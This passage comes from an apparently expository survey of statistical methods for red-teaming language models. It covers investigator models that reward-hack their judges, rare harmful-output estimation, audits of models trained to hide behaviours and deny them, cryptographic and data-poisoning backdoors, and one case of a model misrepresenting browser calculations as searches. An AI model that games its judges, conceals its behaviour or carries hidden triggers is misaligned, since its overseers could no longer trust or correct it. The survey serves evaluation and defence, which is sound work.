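The judge is another weak point. Li and colleagues observed some reward hacking, in which the investigator finds prompts that satisfy the judge without producing the intended behavior. One of their hallucination examples begins with a first-person story about a vampire bite. The target model continues the story, and the judge counts this as endorsing the claim that a bite turns people into vampires. Such errors affect the posterior in the same way as the false alarms for A, except that training pushes the investigator toward prompts on which the judge is wrong.

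Li and colleagues trained the investigator on prompts from UltraChat, a synthetic collection, instead of WildChat, a collection of real conversations that may include attacks written by people. Success on the harmful requests stayed at 100% for the original target, Llama-3.1 8B, but fell from 26% to 0% when they tried the resulting prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two investigators evidently found different prompts, as we would expect if they had different priors.

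### Measuring the distance to the posterior

To find out whether a sampler covers the posterior, we need to compare the two without knowing Z. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, do this by bounding log Z from both sides. In its simplest form, the method gives each prompt the weight

w(x) = prior(x) × elicitation probability(x) / q(x)

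where q(x) is the probability that the sampler proposes x. If we average log w over the sampler's own proposals, we get log Z minus the divergence of q from the posterior, which is a lower bound. If we average it over exact samples from the posterior, we get log Z plus the divergence of the posterior from q, which is an upper bound. Subtracting one from the other removes log Z and leaves the sum of the two divergences.

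For example, a sampler that proposes C 97% of the time and the other toy prompts 1% each has bounds of −5.24 and −4.83, so the divergences add up to 0.41. For a sampler that always proposes C, the lower bound is −5.31 and the upper bound is infinite. The upper bound therefore reveals mode collapse, which barely affects the training objective.

Drawing complete texts and weighting them afterwards wastes most of the computation if few of them are good. Sequential Monte Carlo instead builds many texts in parallel, one token at a time. After each token it copies the promising texts and discards others. Promising texts are hard to recognize before they are finished, so Zhao and colleagues train "twist functions" to estimate how well an unfinished text will turn out. Poor twist functions make the estimate of Z noisier but don't bias it. With this method, the gap between the two bounds on log Z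 is an upper limit on the sum of the divergences.

Zhao and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and sample responses, such as undesirable replies or reviews with a given sentiment. Their infilling task, in which a model writes text that leads to a known ending, comes closest to prompt inversion. To sample prompts instead, the twist function would have to estimate the chance that an unfinished prompt will cause the behavior once it is complete.

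The upper bound also requires exact samples from the posterior. Testers can create one by drawing a prompt from the prior and running the model, because the prompt is then an exact posterior sample for whatever response comes out. For a behavior chosen in advance, they must repeat this until the behavior occurs, which again takes 1/Z runs on average. Coverage is therefore much easier to check for common behaviors than for rare ones. A developer's logs may help, since the prompt behind a real incident is also a posterior sample if the prior describes what users type.

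### Using the model's own posterior

*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different posterior, one that the model itself may compute. Suppose a model learns from sequences of coin flips, where each sequence comes from a coin with its own bias. To predict the next flip as well as possible, the model has to infer the coin's bias from the flips so far. A prompt of mostly heads then changes the output by making a bias towards heads more probable. This resembles Wolf and colleagues' mixture of a good and a bad component, but with a continuous range of components.

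Their method, posterior prefix tuning, looks for a prompt that shifts the model's beliefs towards components that produce the behavior:

1. The model generates 5,000 long sequences without a prompt. The frequencies in each sequence reveal one component, so together they show which components the model considers plausible before it sees a prompt.
2. The method scores each component by how strongly its output shows the behavior.
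3. It adjusts the statistics of the prompt, such as the share of heads, to favor components with high scores. It does this by reweighting the same 5,000 samples, so it doesn't have to run the model again.
4. It converts the best statistics into an actual prompt.

The first step doesn't depend on the behavior, so a tester can reuse the samples for any number of behaviors.

Baker and colleagues tested the method on two small transformers with a vocabulary of two symbols, one trained on coin flips and the other on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. The behaviors were properties of the next four symbols, such as forming balanced brackets. The prompts were six symbols long, so the researchers could check all 64 of them.

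The comparison with GCG was mixed. On the second model, a version of posterior prefix tuning found the best six-symbol prompt for balanced brackets in all ten runs. With prompts of 50 symbols, GCG's prompts produced balanced brackets 61% of the time, compared with about 2% for those from posterior prefix tuning. Variants that used exact samples of the components also failed, so errors in the first step can't explain the difference. For several other behaviors on the same model, posterior prefix tuning did clearly better than GCG.

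The method returns a single prompt that maximizes a score. This answers the red-teamer's question but doesn't estimate the posterior over prompts. The method also relies on the model behaving like a mixture of components that a few numbers can describe, and Baker and colleagues expect real language models to fit this description loosely at best.

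## What can a tester conclude when the full set of prompts cannot be recovered?

Geophysicists have long drawn conclusions about unknowns that they could not recover in full. In the late 1960s, George Backus and Freeman Gilbert wanted to know the Earth's density at each depth, but they had only a limited number of measurements, each of which depended on the densities at many depths. Infinitely many density profiles fit such data, so they estimated the average density around each depth instead of the density at that exact depth. *Novel Bottomonium Results* (2022) describes the same lack of a unique solution in particle physics, where physicists have at most about a hundred data points for a continuous curve.

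If f(x) is the density at depth x, each measurement has the form gᵢ = ∫ Kᵢ(x) f(x) dx, where Kᵢ(x) is the weight of that depth in the measurement. Multiplying the measurements by numbers aᵢ and adding them up gives

Σ aᵢgᵢ = ∫ A(x) f(x) dx, where A(x) = Σ aᵢKᵢ(x)

The left-hand side depends only on the data, so every density profile that fits the data exactly has the same average under the window A. A narrower window usually needs larger multipliers, which amplify measurement errors. *Source Reconstruction as an Inverse Problem* calls this an explicit trade of resolution against stability.

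A functional is a rule that turns a function into a single number. Some functionals can be determined even when the function itself cannot. For example, if we know only that x₁ + x₂ = 2, the mean of the two numbers is 1, and an error of 0.02 in the sum changes the mean by 0.01. Their difference could be anything. To limit the difference, we need outside information, such as a maximum size for both numbers. Backus later developed a theory that uses such constraints. According to *Linear inference problems with deterministic constraints* (2021), the original Backus–Gilbert estimators generally overstate the uncertainty compared with this later theory.

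For prompts, the unknown function is p(x), the probability that prompt x elicits the behavior. The evidence Z = Σ π(x) p(x) is the average of p(x) over the window π, the prior over prompts. Unlike a geophysicist, a tester can choose this window by deciding which distribution to draw prompts from. If they draw n prompts from π and run each one once, the share that produces the behavior estimates Z with a standard error of √(Z(1 − Z)/n), regardless of how many prompts are possible.

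A tester can know the overall incident rate well and still know almost nothing about the most effective prompt. In the toy model, 10,000 runs produce about 60 incidents, and the estimate of the overall rate, Z, is typically within 0.0008 of the true value, 0.0060. Those runs include the most effective prompt, D, only once on average, and there is a 37% chance that they don't include it at all.

### One working prompt

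A tester can prove that at least one prompt causes the behavior by running the model on a prompt that works, however they found it. Under greedy decoding with a deterministic judge, one run is enough. Under sampling, the number of runs needed depends on the bound the tester wants on the prompt's elicitation probability. With 95% confidence, that probability is at least 0.05^(1/k) if all k runs succeed, and at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k) if none do.

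| Runs | Lowest plausible probability if all succeed | Highest plausible probability if none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 29 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 299 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2,995 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

A tester has to estimate a prompt's elicitation probability from new runs, separate from the ones used to find it. Suppose a search tries 1,000 prompts three times each, and every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.1. About one of them will succeed all three times by luck, and the search will report it as the best prompt.

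A few runs can also miss a prompt that only sometimes causes the behavior. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

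A judge that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would make about 63% of the requests appear to work even if none did. But at that error rate, it would probably have flagged far more than 17.9% of the requests for Olmo, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the increase for Llama.

Angell and colleagues also developed a way to estimate a small elicitation probability by importance sampling. They alter the model's hidden states so that it gives harmful responses more often, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful response y by P(y | x)/Q(y | x), where P and Q are its probabilities under the original and altered models. A response that the alteration made 100 times as likely therefore counts as a hundredth of a response. This method gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted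 Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample from the original model and repeatedly shift computation to the unfinished responses that seem most likely to end in the behavior.

A tester who accurately measures the probability of harm for one prompt learns little about the probability for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues found that non-adversarial rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

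### How often the behavior occurs

Ordinary sampling can't estimate Z if the behavior is so rare that it never occurs in the test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested other ways to estimate such probabilities on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The behavior they studied was the model giving a certain token the highest logit. They drew prompts from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or pieces of Python code, and used about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

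Two methods use importance sampling to estimate how often a random prompt makes the model output a given token. They search for prompts that produce the token, then correct the estimate for having favored them. Another method doesn't need to find such a prompt. It records the final hidden states for n random prompts, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would make the model output the token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

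Importance sampling gave the best results, and the artificial states came second. But Wu and Hilton point out that a search for prompts must fail in some cases where the probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, yet a random input produces that hash with probability about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, so we know the size of the preimage without knowing any of its members.

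Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which made the error measure infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a real tester doesn't know the true probabilities. They repeated the comparison with an error measure that allows estimates of zero. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while estimates from the artificial states tended to be too high.

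Parulekar and Liu's method moves through the space of hidden states in stages. For example, it estimates a probability of one in 100 million as eight steps, each with a probability of about one in ten. It was the most accurate method on two of the three models when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the scoring penalized underestimates more heavily, the artificial states did better because their errors were overestimates. None of this work covers realistic behaviors, since it tests for a single unwanted token, which a developer could simply block.

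In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the worst prompt is to elicit a behavior when a model receives many more prompts than its developer tested. They measure the probability that each test prompt elicits the behavior and extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. Their formula assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability by the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts typically elicits the behavior once in a million runs (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), the factor is 2/3. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.002, for 10,000 prompts and 0.017 for 100,000. If the probability for the worst of 1,000 prompts were 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead, the forecast for 100,000 would fall to 0.003.

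Jones and colleagues tested whether a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts could be used to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The prompts were machine-written requests for information about dangerous substances, and the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For the probability of one specific harmful text, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the misses must have been large. Only 34% of the forecasts were underestimates, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

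For real products, the most direct approach is to use real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with one OpenAI model and had its successor write the next reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies with the rates after the new model's release. Across three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

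Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error from changes in users' conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. A much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall as the simulation, but the simulation did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

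### What a test without failures shows

If the behavior has probability Z, the chance that n independent prompts all fail to produce it is (1 − Z)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for Z gives the 95% upper bound

Z ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

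With no failures in 10,000 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.0003. The tester therefore can't rule out 300,000 failures in a billion queries, though the bound doesn't imply that so many are likely. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion queries, the tester would need about three billion prompts without a failure.

The prompts also have to be independent. Test collections often contain many variations of the same few templates, which tend to fail or pass together. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction, described there as a rough guide, that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts count as only about 2,900 independent ones. The upper bound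 on the failure rate then rises to about 0.001, which would allow a million failures in a billion queries.

The bound on the failure rate may no longer hold if the distribution of prompts changes. Suppose a model fails only on prompt D, with probability 0.99, and one test prompt in 10,000 is D. The failure rate is 0.000099. A test of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of finding no failures, and the resulting bound of 0.0003 is correct. If instructions for using D then spread online until 1% of messages are D, the failure rate rises to 0.0099. This is 33 times the bound and would mean 9.9 million failures in a billion queries.

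The tester can still bound Z by assuming that no prompt becomes more than r times as common as it was in the test. Z then can't grow by more than a factor of r. In the example, D becomes 100 times as common, so the bound would have to rise to 0.03. If a prompt had no chance of appearing in the test, r is infinite and the test gives no bound.

Public test collections differ a lot from ordinary use. Kaur compared the wording of two of them with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the collections were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. The comparison didn't cover real attacks, which the collections may still resemble.

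Expert red-teamers choose each prompt in light of the last response, so their prompts are not independent draws from any distribution. Kaur argues that an attack campaign of 100 such prompts counts as a single trial. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how often the same campaign succeeds against models known to be unsafe and against acceptable ones. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Developers rarely publish these rates. Published reports of zero successful attacks are also hard to compare. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that one developer counts repeated attempts at a single task, while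 another counts tasks with up to 30 attempts each.

### Do separate searches find the same strategies?

A developer may care more about a list of the strategies that work than about the rate. If two independent searches return the same list, that suggests the list is nearly complete. The closest evidence for this comes from automated searches for other kinds of flaws.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports a test in which several language models each searched the same software for security flaws twice. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of all the flaws found in either run appeared in both. GLM-5.3, for example, found 127 confirmed flaws in the first run and 115 in the second, with 82 in common.

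Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of an animal population. If the two runs were independent and every flaw were equally easy to find, there would be 127 × 115/82 ≈ 178 flaws, compared with the 160 found in total. The true number is probably higher, because easy flaws tend to turn up in both runs, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

Good agreement can also mean that both searches miss the same kinds of prompts. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), Gemini Flash-Lite was the most reliable of the models, fully breaking into a test system in 85% of its runs. But it never tried reusing passwords from one service on another, so more runs would probably miss attacks of that kind too.

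Different searchers can find what others miss. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compared automated reviews of a scientific test set with a list of its known errors. Gemini 3.0 Flash alone found 45.8% of the errors, and five models together found 83.3%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An automated investigator questioned each model and guessed its behavior up to ten times. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

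When they gave the investigator summaries from Petri, an auditing program that runs long test conversations, its success rate fell slightly to 30.9%. But it found different behaviors:

| Hidden behavior | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

A tester who used only one of these methods would have a misleading picture of which behaviors are easy to find. The investigator had to name the behavior but not list the prompts that cause it, so its success rate may not carry over to lists of strategies. Some auditors also refuse to play a malicious user. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), this makes estimates of catastrophic risk too optimistic.

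No search can show that a list of strategies is complete, but random sampling can show that it includes all the common ones. Suppose an auditor sorts 1,000 independent incidents by strategy. At most 125 strategies can each cause 0.8% or more of all incidents, and each has a chance of at most 0.992¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003 of not appearing in the sample. The chance that the list misses any of them is therefore at most 125 times this, or about 4%. This assumes that people can agree on which strategy each prompt uses, and it covers only the distribution that the incidents came from, so the list may not include strategies that attackers invent later.

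### Triggers that no feasible search can find

Someone who builds a model can hide a trigger from testers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves two results about this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

The first result uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. An input with a valid signature hidden in it gets the category the attacker wants, and all other inputs get the normal result. If forging signatures is computationally infeasible, a tester who can only query the model cannot find an input on which it differs from the original, because that input would contain a forged signature. The attacker can produce as many signed inputs as they like, so the preimage may be huge even though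 the tester cannot find any of it.

The second result holds even if the tester can read all of the model's weights and training data, but only for certain training methods that rely on randomly chosen features of the input. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random choices. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering.

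A trigger can be infeasible to find even if it is unique. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret password of 20 random letters, and its weights contain only the password's hash. A tester who reads the weights may notice the check, but can't turn the hash back into the password. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 600 billion years. The solution exists and is almost certainly unique, but Hadamard's conditions don't cover how long it takes to find.

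The usual reply is that these are worst-case constructions, and that ordinary training doesn't build signature checks into a model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a version of this for attackers who can only add training examples, labeled by whether they contain the trigger. If training on these examples teaches the model to recognize new triggers, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and get a working copy of the trigger rule. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is infeasible to learn from examples.

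Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as prompts. In one experiment, the trigger was a large number at one secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models recognized new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies did almost as well. In the other, the trigger depended on a secret calculation with all 16 numbers. The attacked models memorized most of their training examples, but they and the defender's copies did no better than chance on new examples.

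This is reassuring about backdoors that arise from training data, but it doesn't solve the tester's main problem. The defender needs representative examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't automatically provide them. When an automated search had to supply the examples, the defender could still learn rules that required up to eight secret phrases together, but needed more of them. With ten phrases, most attempts failed.

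The conclusions a tester can draw about hidden triggers therefore depend on who trained the model. A developer who controlled the whole training process has little reason to expect a cryptographic backdoor. A customer who received the finished weights from an untrusted supplier can't rule one out by testing. Disabling possible triggers may serve that customer better than looking for them, and Kaneko cites a 2025 defense by Goldwasser and others that removes backdoors without first detecting them.
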